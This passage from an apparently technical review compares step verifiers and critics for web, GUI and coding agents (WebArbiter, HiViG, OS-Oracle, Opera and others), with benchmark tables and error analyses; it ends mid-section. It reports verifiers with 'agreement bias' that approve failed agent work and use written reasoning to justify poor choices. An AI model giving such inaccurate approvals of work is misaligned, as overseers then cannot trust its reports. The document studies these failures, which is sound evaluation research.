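Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the verifier misreads the dates at the top of the page, it will probably do so for both candidates, and the two errors will cancel when the software compares totals. If every error on the four irrelevant items were shared, the totals would pick the better action 90% of the time, the same as the single question. If half the judgments on those items were shared and the rest were independent, the totals would pick the better action about 84% of the time.

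Asking a single question works only if the verifier can identify which checklist item matters. If it picks an irrelevant one, the choice of action is a coin flip. In the example with independent errors, the verifier would have to pick the right item about 72% of the time to match the totals.

An agent can avoid judging irrelevant items again by carrying over their marks. *Avenir-Web* (2026), a web agent that tracks its progress with a list of two to six outcomes, instructs the model to update exactly one item after each action. If this rule were applied to candidate actions, each candidate would get the same marks on everything except the item being updated. But if an action completed one item and undid another, the rule would miss one of the changes. For example, choosing a room might reset the dates.

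### Comparing two actions

A verifier that compares two actions directly can ignore what they have in common. Zhang, Tang and colleagues built such a verifier in *WebArbiter* (2026). For each pair of actions, it summarises the page, writes weighted criteria and uses them to pick the better action. To choose among five candidates, the software runs a knockout tournament of these comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks on GitLab, a site for developing software. In one, the agent had to create a milestone, and the menu entry "Issues" led straight to the right page. Web-Shepherd's checklist included finding the milestone option under "Project information", so Web-Shepherd marked that detour "In Progress" and the direct route "No". WebArbiter rated the direct route higher.

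In the other task, the agent had to find a particular merge request, a proposal to add code to a project. Opening an unrelated request earned two "Yes" marks out of five, for accessing a merge request and for reviewing its content, while starting a search for the right one earned none. The checklist was written as if any merge request the agent opened would be the right one.

Zhang and colleagues also built WebPRMBench, a test with 1,150 steps from four sources. They measured best-of-N accuracy, the share of steps on which the verifier prefers the correct action to all four wrong ones. The table gives those results and success rates on WebArena-Lite, including those for the type of site where the checklist did best, the back office of an online shop (labelled CMS).

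| Test | Web-Shepherd 8B | WebArbiter 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WebPRMBench, best-of-N accuracy | 43.28% | 74.60% |
| WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o-mini as agent | 34.34% | 40.52% |
| – CMS tasks only | 45.71% | 42.86% |
| WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o as agent | 40.65% | 47.01% |
| – CMS tasks only | 42.86% | 42.86% |

The overall figures are averages across site types, which is why Web-Shepherd's 34.34% differs slightly from the 34.55% of tasks it solved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checklists suit the CMS tasks because those tasks follow standard patterns. This is plausible, but the checklist led there by a single task out of 35.

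WebPRMBench's average gives equal weight to its 707 steps from Mind2Web and its 30 steps from AssistantBench, a set of research tasks on live websites. Weighting every step equally would shrink WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd from 31 points to about 23, with WebArbiter at roughly 82% and Web-Shepherd at roughly 58%.

A verifier's accuracy can depend heavily on which wrong actions the test includes. Web-Shepherd was right on 94% to 96% of the WebArena steps in its own benchmark, but only 44% of those in WebPRMBench, which draws its wrong actions from a wider range of models.

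### Stated criteria helped on unfamiliar sites

Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of their verifier from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to find out where the improvement came from. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on WebPRMBench. WorkArena is a set of tasks in office software.

| Version | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.18% | 42.79% | 53.33% | 35.85% | 42.78% |
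| Trained to give only a verdict | 60.91% | 52.73% | 56.67% | 52.88% | 55.80% |
| Trained to reason without stated criteria | 94.34% | 41.50% | 40.20% | 44.60% | 55.16% |
| WebArbiter | 89.53% | 68.66% | 70.00% | 70.19% | 74.60% |

Reasoning without stated criteria produced the best result on Mind2Web, which has the kind of sites that all the training data came from. On the other three sources, it did much worse than the full version and worse than giving only a verdict. The criteria therefore seem to help the verifier apply what it has learned to new sites. They made less difference on familiar sites, where they may have lowered the score by a few points.

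The criteria are a form of checklist. In the milestone task, WebArbiter checked whether the button existed, whether clicking it served the goal and whether doing so avoided a detour. These criteria apply to the current decision, while Web-Shepherd's items describe the route through the whole task. The ablation is therefore evidence for writing down criteria, and a reason to write them for each decision.

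The weights are less reliable than they look. In one example they add up to 110%, and no software uses them in a calculation. The verifier can also use them to justify a poor choice. When an agent was trying to open its to-do list, the verifier gave the most weight to correctness and safety and chose hovering over the link instead of clicking it, although hovering did nothing. In another case, the verifier approved a click on an element number that didn't match the intended button, because the agent's explanation sounded right.

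### What else differs between the two systems

The gap between Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter can't be credited to the form of the output alone:

| | Web-Shepherd 8B | WebArbiter 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per judgment | one | two |
| Criteria | subgoals for the whole task | new criteria for each pair |
| Base model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training | imitating written feedback and marks | imitating a stronger model's comparisons, then reinforcement learning on the verdict |
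| Judgments needed for five candidates | 25 | 4 |
| WebArena-Lite tasks | 165 | apparently 155 |

The last row is an inference from the percentages for each type of site. Zhang and colleagues also copied Web-Shepherd's success rates from its paper instead of rerunning it. Differences in the software around the agent can matter more than the verifier. The basic GPT-4o agent in *WebOperator* solved 47.74% of its tasks, while GPT-4o solved 31.52% in Web-Shepherd's tests. Even without these complications, a gap of 6 points on about 160 tasks has a standard error of more than 5 points.

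The second stage of training accounts for a large part of the benchmark result. After being trained to imitate the stronger model's comparisons on 10,000 pairs, the verifier reached 60.25% on WebPRMBench. Reinforcement learning on the remaining 20,000 pairs raised this to 74.60%. The verifier's output had the same form after both stages, but the second stage also added data.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested pairwise comparisons without the reinforcement learning. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, they trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the 10,000 comparisons from WebArbiter's first stage. It had nearly twice Web-Shepherd's accuracy on the three WebPRMBench sources outside Mind2Web (64.62% against 33.14%), but its average success rate on WebArena-Lite, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, was slightly lower (32.92% against 34.34%). A large lead on the benchmark therefore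 doesn't guarantee that the agent completes more tasks.

Peng and colleagues then changed the wrong actions in the training data. Many of the original ones were easy to reject because they referred to elements that weren't on the page or used a different type of action. People also judged 30 of 100 sampled ones to be valid alternatives. The new data paired the correct action mostly with plausible actions of the same type on real elements, such as a neighbouring date in a booking calendar. Of 100 sampled alternatives in the new data, 12 were valid. Training on these pairs raised the success rate to 36.31% with GPT-4o-mini and from 38.15% to 46.11% with GPT-4o. The verifier still compared two actions and picked the better one.

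Giving the verifier more information had an even larger effect on ranking. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gave the verdict-only version of the Qwen2.5-7B verifier a prediction of how each action would change the page. Best-of-N accuracy on WebPRMBench rose from 55.80% to 72.70%, close to that of the full WebArbiter, without a checklist, stated criteria or written reasoning. The predictions came from a model trained to describe the changes that distinguish one action's result from another's. Predictions from a model trained to reproduce the full next page raised accuracy only to 67.63%.

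The same predictions helped an agent choose among its own proposed actions. In this setup, GPT-4o solved 13.94% of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks when it proposed one action per step, and 21.82% when it proposed five and picked one. When it also saw the predicted results of each action, it solved 28.48%, or 11 more tasks than when it picked without them.

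## Do written critiques help an agent repair a step?

In several experiments, agents that received written critiques completed more tasks than unaided agents. Few of these experiments separate the effect of the written critique from that of a better verifier or a second try. The clearest test used questions with a single right answer. Explaining why an answer was wrong helped more than just saying "incorrect" when the model started again, but the explanation sometimes did harm when the model edited its old answer.

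### When every candidate is bad

The main argument for critiques is that they can lead an agent to an action that wasn't among the candidates. Suppose half of the agent's steps are easy, and any action it proposes for them has a 0.8 probability of being good. The other half are hard, and the agent never proposes a good action for them without help. A verifier passes 80% of good actions and rejects 80% of bad ones. After a rejection, the agent proposes a second action, which the software executes without checking it.

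On an easy step, the first action is good and passes with probability 0.64, and the verifier rejects it, rightly or wrongly, with probability 0.32. If the agent learns only that the verifier rejected the action, the chance of executing a good one is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896.

The chance is zero on a hard step, so the average is 44.8%. Best-of-two selection with the same binary verifier gives the same average, and even a perfect verifier choosing between two actions would reach only 48%.

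Now suppose a critique makes the second action good half the time on hard steps. The verifier rejects 80% of the bad first actions on those steps, so the chance of a good action there rises from 0 to 40%, and the average rises to 64.8%.

A critique can also talk the agent out of a good action. On easy steps, the verifier wrongly rejects a good action with probability 0.16. If the critique then leaves the agent with only a 0.2 chance of proposing another good one, success on easy steps falls to

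0.64 + 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.80.

The average is still 60%, well above the result without critiques. But if only a tenth of the steps were hard, the agent would execute a good action on 76% of steps with critiques and 80.6% with rejections alone. Critiques are therefore most useful to an agent that often gets stuck and whose verifier rarely rejects good actions.

### What HiViG adds to a verdict

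Lee and colleagues' verifier, HiViG, runs twice at each step. Before the agent plans, the verifier compares the last two screenshots and updates a short record of what the agent has achieved, such as opening a folder and finding it empty.

After the agent proposes a click, the software draws a marker at its exact position on the screenshot. HiViG identifies what is under the marker and predicts what the click will do before grading it. If the grade is "Bad", HiViG is prompted to explain how the interface works, so that the agent can deduce the right action itself.

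Lee and colleagues trained HiViG from the model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 52,000 examples. For the error check, they used 16,000 correct actions and 16,000 that another model had altered to include a mistake. They tested HiViG with two agents, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-3-Flash, on 154 web tasks (WebArenaLite-v2), 138 smartphone tasks (AndroidLab) and 145 desktop tasks (WindowsAgentArena).

Every method could call the agent at most twice per step. Verifiers that return a score chose between two actions, while critics could send one action back for revision. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three benchmarks. The main results come from single runs, but Lee and colleagues also ran the Qwen experiments three times.

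| Verifier | Output | Qwen, single run | Qwen, three runs | Gemini, single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.0% | 30.7% | 41.4% |
| OpenCUA prompt, 8B | score | 32.4% | 32.3% | 41.0% |
| SE-WSM prompt, 8B | score | 29.7% | 31.1% | 40.9% |
| CGI prompt, 8B | critique | 29.2% | 30.8% | 39.9% |
| CGI prompt, 32B | critique | 32.5% | 31.5% | 41.2% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | critique | 32.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
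| HiViG, 8B | critique and record | 38.3% | 38.0% | 50.4% |

HiViG clearly improved both agents, and Qwen's gain is unlikely to be due to chance because it was measured over three runs. Qwen's success rate rose from 12.6% to 25.5% on the web tasks, but only from 35.1% to 36.7% on the desktop tasks.

The other rows provide no evidence that critiques are generally better than scores. The two scoring prompts and the smaller CGI critic all use the same untrained 8B model. The CGI prompt tells the model to assess whether an action contributes to the task, is feasible and is efficient, and the agent receives the written analysis. Over three runs, the agent reached 30.8% with this critique, compared with 31.1% and 32.3% with the two scores. This is the experiment's closest comparison of critiques and scores, although the prompts also differ in content.

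### Most of the gain came from the record

Lee and colleagues tested the record and the check separately on the 154 web tasks:

| Version | Qwen | Tasks | Gemini | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 13.0% | 20 | 30.5% | 47 |
| Check with critique | 21.4% | 33 | 35.1% | 54 |
| Record only | 23.4% | 36 | 42.9% | 66 |
| Both | 25.3% | 39 | 45.5% | 70 |

The record alone accounts for 16 of the 19 tasks that Qwen gained and 19 of the 23 that Gemini gained. The agent reads the record before proposing an action, so it isn't a critique of that action. It mainly stops the agent from repeating things that have already failed. Using the record alone is also faster than using both parts. With Qwen, a step took 8.2 seconds unaided, 11.5 with the record and 17.4 with both parts.

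Without the record, the check helped the agent solve 13 more tasks with Qwen and 7 more with Gemini. Adding the check to the record helped it solve only 3 or 4 more, which could be chance. Lee and colleagues argue that the two parts fix different problems, because the agent solved nine tasks only when given just the record and seven only when given just the check. But two runs of the same agent would also solve somewhat different tasks, so some of these differences are probably random.

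The accuracy of the check also mattered. Qwen's success rate on the web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%, or by seven tasks, without the marker, and by the same amount when the training explanations relied on guesses about an action's result instead of the recorded result. The verifier still returned a critique in both cases.

In one example, the agent announced a click on the "Sales" menu, but its coordinates pointed to the "Catalog" icon next to it. GUI-Critic-R1 approved the action because the announcement made sense. HiViG used the marker to identify the icon and rejected the click.

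Lee and colleagues didn't test a version that returns only "Bad" and lets the agent try again, so we can't tell from their results how much of the check's benefit came from the explanation. The verdict and a second try might have been enough in many cases.

HiViG's text can also be wrong. In one smartphone task, the agent closed the detailed view of an alarm, but HiViG recorded that the agent had deleted it. This kind of mistake can affect every later step because the agent plans from the record.

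### Equal accuracy, unequal results

GUI-Critic-R1, a model trained on smartphone tasks, also writes critiques before an action runs. It raised Qwen's success rate on AndroidLab from 44.4% to 49.0% over three runs, but lowered Gemini's from 58.0% to 53.6%. The number of web tasks Gemini completed also fell, from 47 to 34.

Overall accuracy doesn't explain this, since GUI-Critic-R1 judged 59.5% of 738 human-labelled proposed actions correctly and HiViG judged 59.3%. But the two make different mistakes. HiViG rejected only 1.9% of good actions, and its published scores imply that it caught about a fifth of the bad ones. GUI-Critic-R1's scores imply that it caught about 30% of the bad actions but rejected more than 10% of the good ones.

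False rejections add up over a whole task. If they were independent, an agent that proposed 15 good actions in a row would have a 25% chance of at least one false rejection at HiViG's rate, and a 79% chance at a rate of 10%. This is a plausible reason for the harm to Gemini, which proposed more good actions that could be wrongly rejected, but it isn't proven because the labelled actions came from a different, weaker agent.

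### Some agents can't use the feedback

Wu and colleagues built the set of 738 labelled actions to test their own verifier, OS-Oracle. If OS-Oracle outputs "No", the agent must propose another action, up to three times.

A good critique can identify a mistake and how to fix it. In one example from the OS-Oracle paper, the task was to create a calendar event at 17:00, and the agent was about to confirm 18:00. OS-Oracle rejected the click, with a critique that the agent should go back and change the time. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, approved the click on the grounds that confirming the time was the normal next step.

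Wu and colleagues tested three verifiers with two agents on AndroidWorld and on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The agents were UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating interfaces, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger general-purpose model.

| Verifier | Accuracy on labelled actions | UI-TARS, OSWorld | UI-TARS, AndroidWorld | Qwen, OSWorld | Qwen, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.2% | 31.6% | 5.0% | 22.4% |
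| OS-Oracle | 68.0% | 31.0% | 33.6% | 11.6% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 4.7% | 24.0% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 24.2% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 29.4% |

With OS-Oracle, UI-TARS gained about 2 points on each benchmark, while Qwen gained 6.6 and 9.5. Wu and colleagues think UI-TARS gained less because its ability to follow instructions is limited, so it often can't turn a correct critique into a better action. They call Qwen the stronger agent for this reason, although it completed fewer tasks unaided.

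Qwen's low starting point may also explain its gain. It made more mistakes, so OS-Oracle had more to catch. On AndroidWorld, Qwen with OS-Oracle only reached about the level of UI-TARS alone. As in Web-Shepherd's revision test, the extra tries might also have helped without the written critiques. Repeating the experiment with a bare "No" in place of the critiques would show whether Qwen gained from the explanations or from the retries.

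The table also shows that a critic's accuracy on labelled actions is a poor predictor of an agent's success in live tasks. GPT-4o judged more of the labelled actions correctly than GUI-Critic-R1 did, yet Qwen did better with GUI-Critic-R1 on both benchmarks.

A written critique can contradict its verdict. When Wu and colleagues trained their verifier without rewarding consistency, the two disagreed in nearly 10% of cases. In one case, the verifier wrote that the agent should leave a welcome screen instead of pressing "Get started", but then approved the click with "Yes". A gate that checks only the verdict would have allowed the click without passing the objection to the agent. Adding a consistency reward cut the disagreements to 0.4%, with slightly lower accuracy.

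### "Incorrect", a reason or a fix

In *VerifiAgent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) varied the feedback but kept the verifier the same. GPT-4o answered questions from the datasets MATH (mathematics), ProverQA (logic) and StrategyQA (general knowledge). A verifier, also based on GPT-4o, checked each answer with a tool such as a Python interpreter, a logic solver or a search engine.

When the verifier judged an answer incorrect, the model was given the word "Incorrect", either alone, with a reason, or with a reason and a suggested fix, and then tried again. It wrote a new answer in one version of the test and edited the old one in the other. The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly afterwards.

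| Feedback | New answer: MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA | Edited answer: MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 69.4% | 75.3% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| "Incorrect" | 69.7% | 76.0% | 84.3% | 71.7% | 77.3% | 84.7% |
| With a reason | 74.9% | 77.0% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| With a reason and a fix | 73.4% | 77.6% | 86.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 83.8% |

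When the model started again, the verdict alone had almost no effect. Most of the benefit came from explaining what was wrong, which raised accuracy by another 5.2 points in mathematics and by 1.0 and 1.3 points in the other two subjects. The suggested fix added little and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 1.5 points.

For editing, by contrast, more detailed feedback helped only slightly in mathematics. In logic, the bare verdict "Incorrect" gave 77.3% and the full feedback gave 74.3%, lower than before any feedback. Han and colleagues conclude that writing a new answer is consistently better than editing, but their figures support this only for detailed feedback. With the bare verdict, editing did better than writing a new answer on all three datasets.

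This is good evidence that a reason can help more than a label, because the verifier and the rejected answers were the same. But the reasons also contained tool results, such as a calculation or a search, that the model didn't have when it first answered, and this information may be why they helped. The differences in logic and general knowledge are small, and Han and colleagues give no measure of chance variation for them.

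The test also used whole answers to questions rather than an agent's individual steps. Replacing a proposed click is similar to writing a new answer, because the agent hasn't acted yet. Repairing code the agent has already changed is closer to editing an existing answer, where the detailed feedback was less reliable.

### Filtering critiques before the agent reads them

*Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026) tested critiques on long coding tasks with newer models. A critic reviews the agent's work every few turns, and also when the agent seems stuck or says it has finished. The critic can stay silent or raise one problem, with evidence, the smallest correction and a way to check the fix. The same model then audits the critique in a separate call, and can block it but not rewrite it.

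The table gives success rates over three runs with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, the SWE-Bench Pro sample has 100, and DeepSWE has 113 long engineering tasks.

| Verifier | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% ± 1.7 | 75.3% ± 1.2 | 32.4% ± 1.0 |
| Critique of recent steps | 68.9% ± 3.2 | 77.7% ± 2.5 | 36.6% ± 3.1 |
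| Score, with text after a rejection | 71.2% ± 2.6 | 78.7% ± 2.3 | 38.9% ± 2.3 |
| Checklist, with text after a rejection | 71.9% ± 4.5 | 78.3% ± 3.2 | 39.5% ± 2.8 |
| Opera without audits | 68.5% ± 2.2 | 78.3% ± 2.1 | 36.9% ± 1.8 |
| Opera | 73.8% ± 2.3 | 79.3% ± 3.5 | 41.3% ± 3.1 |

All of these verifiers helped, and Opera had the highest average on each benchmark. But the comparison doesn't show which form of feedback works best, because the score and checklist verifiers also gave the agent written feedback on what was missing. Opera's 1.9-point lead over the checklist on Terminal-Bench has a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be chance.

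The audits have a larger effect. Without them, Opera's gain fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE. Mei and colleagues removed both audits together, so part of this may come from losing the second, which checks that a problem is solved before the critic drops it. Still, the result suggests that many plausible critiques do more harm than good. An agent can't easily tell which ones to ignore unless they include something it can test, such as a counterexample.

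When Opera sent a critique, more capable agents solved more of the tasks they had always failed without it, but they also failed more of the tasks they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that these agents act on feedback more readily, whether it is right or wrong. If so, the instruction-following ability that Wu and colleagues consider necessary also makes a bad critique more damaging.

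Critiques can help even when the critic and the agent are the same model. When Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash critiqued their own work, their solve rates on DeepSWE each rose by 6.2 points, although they used more computation than the unaided agents. But critiques couldn't make up for missing ability in the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which solved no DeepSWE tasks with any critic.

A correct critique can fail because the agent doesn't follow it, or because following it doesn't fix the problem. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, the agent added the check the critic suggested, and the required test still failed. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore scores a critique together with the revision it leads to. The score reflects whether the critique is valid, whether the model follows it, and whether the revision improves what was criticized.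 If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 51% of critiques would lead to a repair.

### A second try at watering a plant

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) tested critiques on GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that controlled simulated robots with numerical commands. In one task, the robot had to water a plant with a spray bottle, and the model's first attempt ran out of time.

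Du and colleagues then ran two new attempts from the same starting position. In both, they told GPT-6 Astra that the earlier attempt had failed and gave it three notes it had written during that attempt about its intentions. In one, they also gave it critiques of the three corresponding actions, written by another instance of the same model. The first critique was that the nozzle still faced away from the plant after the robot had turned the bottle.

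Without the critiques, the robot pulled the trigger while the bottle pointed away from the plant, but with them it turned the nozzle towards the plant and completed the task. The final success fits the first critique, so it is plausible that the feedback helped.

One pair of attempts can show that a current model can succeed after such feedback, but not how often the feedback is the reason it succeeds. If GPT-6 Astra succeeded in half of its attempts regardless of critiques, a failure followed by a success would occur 25% of the time. The successful attempt was also much longer, with 164 calls to the simulator compared with 12 in the failed one. And the critiques arrived between attempts, when the critic had already seen the results, so it had more information than a critic that checks an action before it runs.

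Du and colleagues' larger tests show why useful critiques are hard to write. People labelled 400 robot actions as successful or not and gave a cause for each failure. Claude Fable 5.2 judged the outcome correctly for 78% of actions and named the right cause for 73% of the failures, compared with 55% and 32% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two models did about as well on causes as on outcomes: GPT-6 Astra (79% of outcomes and 81% of causes) and Muse-Glimmer-30B, which Du and colleagues had fine-tuned for this job (76% and 74%). The other models explain failures less reliably than they judge outcomes.

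These judgments depended on information about what the robot was trying to do. Without the agent's note about its intention, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy in judging outcomes fell from 79% to 25%, because it marked most actions as impossible to verify. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the stated intention misled critics that accepted it without checking. A critic needs the intention to determine what to check, but it has to examine the screen or the scene to determine whether the action will achieve it.

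## What errors do detailed evaluations add?

Detailed evaluations add steps that can go wrong, such as writing a checklist and turning its items into a number. The extra detail can help a verifier use the information it already has, but it doesn't supply new information. If the verifier misreads the cancellation policy on the hotel site, it will label the €118 room "good", give it a high score, tick the wrong checklist item or write a critique in its favor, depending on the format.

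### Where a detailed critic goes wrong

In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 errors that a detailed critic made on CUARewardBench, a set of desktop tasks in which people marked key actions as good or bad. The critic divides a finished attempt into groups of steps that share a subgoal. For each group, it writes the target state, the rules and a sensible procedure. It then labels each action and each group for whether it worked and how much it contributed. Software converts the labels into scores. Shang and colleagues built the critic for training, so its input includes what happened after each action, which isn't available to a gate at run time.

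| Cause of the error | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge of the application | 27 | 41.5% | Expecting the password manager where the task needs the cookie settings |
| Misread screen or interaction | 15 | 23.1% | Taking a filter to be on when it was off |
| Missed condition in the instruction | 12 | 18.5% | Ignoring a required time range |
| Overrated subgoal | 11 | 16.9% | Crediting the resizing of one layer when the task was to resize the whole image |

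The first two causes account for 42 of the 65 errors, and a different output format wouldn't supply the missing facts. In one case, the agent had to open the latest email in a folder of bills. The list showed an invoice dated 3/1/2024 and a receipt dated 12/1/2024. The receipt is later whether the day or the month comes first, but the critic judged the invoice to be newer and gave the click on it 1.0, the top score on its six-value scale. The lower scores don't help when the critic fails to detect its mistake.

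A checklist might keep a critic from missing conditions, although this critic already wrote out the rules for each group and still missed 12. The overrated subgoals, however, come from a part of the evaluation that a simple verdict on each action wouldn't have.

That part still prevented more errors than it caused. The published error rates imply the following counts for 182 good and 164 bad actions, all judged by the same model, Qwen3.6-27B:

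| Version of the critic | Bad actions approved | Good actions rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 44 | 21 | 65 |
| Without the written rules and procedure | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Without group scores | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| OpenCUA prompt | 104 | 9 | 113 |
| SE-WSM prompt | 46 | 55 | 101 |

Group scores led to 13 more false rejections but caught 30 more bad actions. Extra computation doesn't fully explain the full critic's higher accuracy. Shang and colleagues ran the SE-WSM prompt three times and took the majority verdict, which used slightly more text than the full critic. This raised accuracy from 70.8% to 73.4%, compared with 81.2% for the full critic.

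The last two rows show how much the prompt affects a verifier's strictness. An experiment that compares two forms of evaluation may therefore be comparing a lenient prompt with a strict one.

The full critic also did much worse on CUAStepBench, where people labelled every step instead of a few key ones. It found 57.0% of the errors, but only 30.9% of the steps it flagged were errors. If a gate had the same precision, more than two thirds of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

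### Verifiers tend to approve

Models that read screenshots to verify an agent's work tend to err toward approving it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this "agreement bias" in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They had 14 verifiers judge about 1,300 attempts at tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld. The agents had succeeded on 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 22% of the OSWorld tasks. Each verifier saw the whole attempt and rated it a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as approval. The table shows five of the verifiers.

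| Verifier | Successes approved | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |

All 14 models approved at least 80% of the successes, but none caught more than 78% of the failures. Stronger models showed less bias, so today's best models may do better. But the bias hadn't disappeared in 2026. Qwen3.6-27B with the OpenCUA prompt approved 63% of the bad actions in Shang and colleagues' test.

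Asking for written reasoning barely helped. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 44% of failures without it and 47% with it. The verifier often used the reasoning to justify approving a failure. For example, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searched, put the first result in the cart and stopped. The verifier called this a success, although the agent had neither compared prices nor checked out.

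A third level helped more, which is evidence against purely binary labels. The same verifier caught 36% of the failed web attempts when it could answer only "success" or "failure", and 47% when it could also answer "partial success". It apparently used "partial success" for some attempts that it wouldn't call failures. Across 28 ways of asking for the verdict, scales with more than three levels brought no meaningful further improvement.

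When the verifier scored web attempts on a ten-point scale, it put 74% of them in the top tenth of the scale and caught only 37% of the failures. Calibration raised the share of failures caught to just 40%. It moved the large cluster of scores from the top to between 0.5 and 0.6, but it couldn't separate successes from failures that had received the same score.

Repeated verdicts held more information than a single verdict. Andrade and colleagues asked for eight verdicts on each attempt and calibrated the share of "success" verdicts using 605 attempts with known outcomes. The verifier then caught 68% of failures, but the share of successes it approved fell from 92% to 77%. A majority vote over eight verdicts caught only 40% of failures because it had the same bias as a single verdict.

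### People agree less on finer judgments

Developers usually test and calibrate verifiers against human judgments, but people also find detailed evaluation harder. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, which fills in a checklist for a finished attempt and gives a separate yes/no verdict on the outcome. Pairs of annotators judged about a hundred web attempts with the same checklist in front of them. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

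κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Question | Same answer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent achieve the user's goal? | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Did the agent carry out the task well? | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Is the checklist score at least 0.8? | 68.9% | 0.36 |

Part of the disagreement in the last row comes from the cut-off, since scores of 0.78 and 0.82 are close but fall on opposite sides of it. Without the cut-off, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average. The verifier's scores had almost the same correlation with the human scores, 0.61.

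The verifier thus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a modest standard for a score with two decimal places. A 0.1 difference between the scores of two candidate actions is half the average difference between two people scoring the same attempt. Rankings can still be reliable if one person is consistently stricter, because the strictness cancels out when that person's scores are compared with each other.

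After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, often because the verifier had found a problem they had missed. Their agreement on how well the agent had carried out the task stayed at 72.8%. Detailed reasoning seems to have helped people find specific mistakes but not agree on how much those mistakes should count.

### One mistake, several deductions

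When checklist items depend on each other, one mistake can lower the score several times. Suppose the checklist items for a hotel booking are choosing the right month, comparing prices for those nights, booking those nights, choosing a double room and getting free cancellation. An agent that picks April instead of March but does everything else properly fails the first three items and scores 2/5. An agent that books a non-refundable twin room in the right month makes two separate mistakes and scores 3/5.

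The Universal Verifier avoids this by scoring each item based on what the agent knew at that point. In one task, the agent had to find which member across two boy bands had the longest last name, then look up that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for choosing the wrong person but not for the lookup.

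Under this rule, the agent that chose April would score 4/5. That score describes its work more fairly, but the user would still have a booking for the wrong month, so the verifier needs its separate verdict on the outcome.

Dependent items also multiply the verifier's own mistakes. If each of n items has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

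σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging five checklist items with independent errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84σ², so five items are barely more reliable than one. Errors can be correlated when items depend on the same information. For example, a verifier that misreads the month will probably get all three items about a date wrong.

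Checklists can also contain "phantom" items, which the user never asked for. In one of the Universal Verifier's tasks, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by the performers. An early checklist also included items for ticket information and links to the event and the songs, and the agent scored 5/9, which counted as a failure. Without the extra items, the same five points gave 5/6, which counted as a success.

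Some checklist items apply only under certain conditions. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic ones are unavailable, so it isn't clear in advance which item will count. The Universal Verifier marks such items as conditional and leaves out those that turn out not to apply.

These faults are a reason to improve checklists rather than abandon them. During development, the verifier's agreement with people (κ) rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 versions, and the study attributes roughly half of the gain to checklist design. It calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from the development history rather than a controlled test.

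The finished Universal Verifier approved only 1% and 8% of failed attempts on two datasets. WebJudge, an existing verifier without a checklist, approved 7% and 26% with the same underlying model, GPT-5.2. The two differ in more than the checklist, because the Universal Verifier also picks out the relevant screenshots for each item. Its strictness also led it to reject nearly a third of the successful attempts.

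Even a well-designed process for writing checklists adds some randomness. With identical prompts, agreement on the outcome (κ) varied between 0.64 and 0.71 because the model wrote somewhat different checklists on each run.

### Write the criteria before looking

Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote and filled in the checklist in a single model call. The model tended to write lenient items that it could see the agent had satisfied, or items that matched what the agent had done instead of what the user wanted. The developers therefore had the model write the checklist from the task alone.

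Andrade and colleagues tested a similar separation directly. Before judging an attempt, their verifier uses only the instruction and the first screenshot to describe how people usually do such a task. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks.

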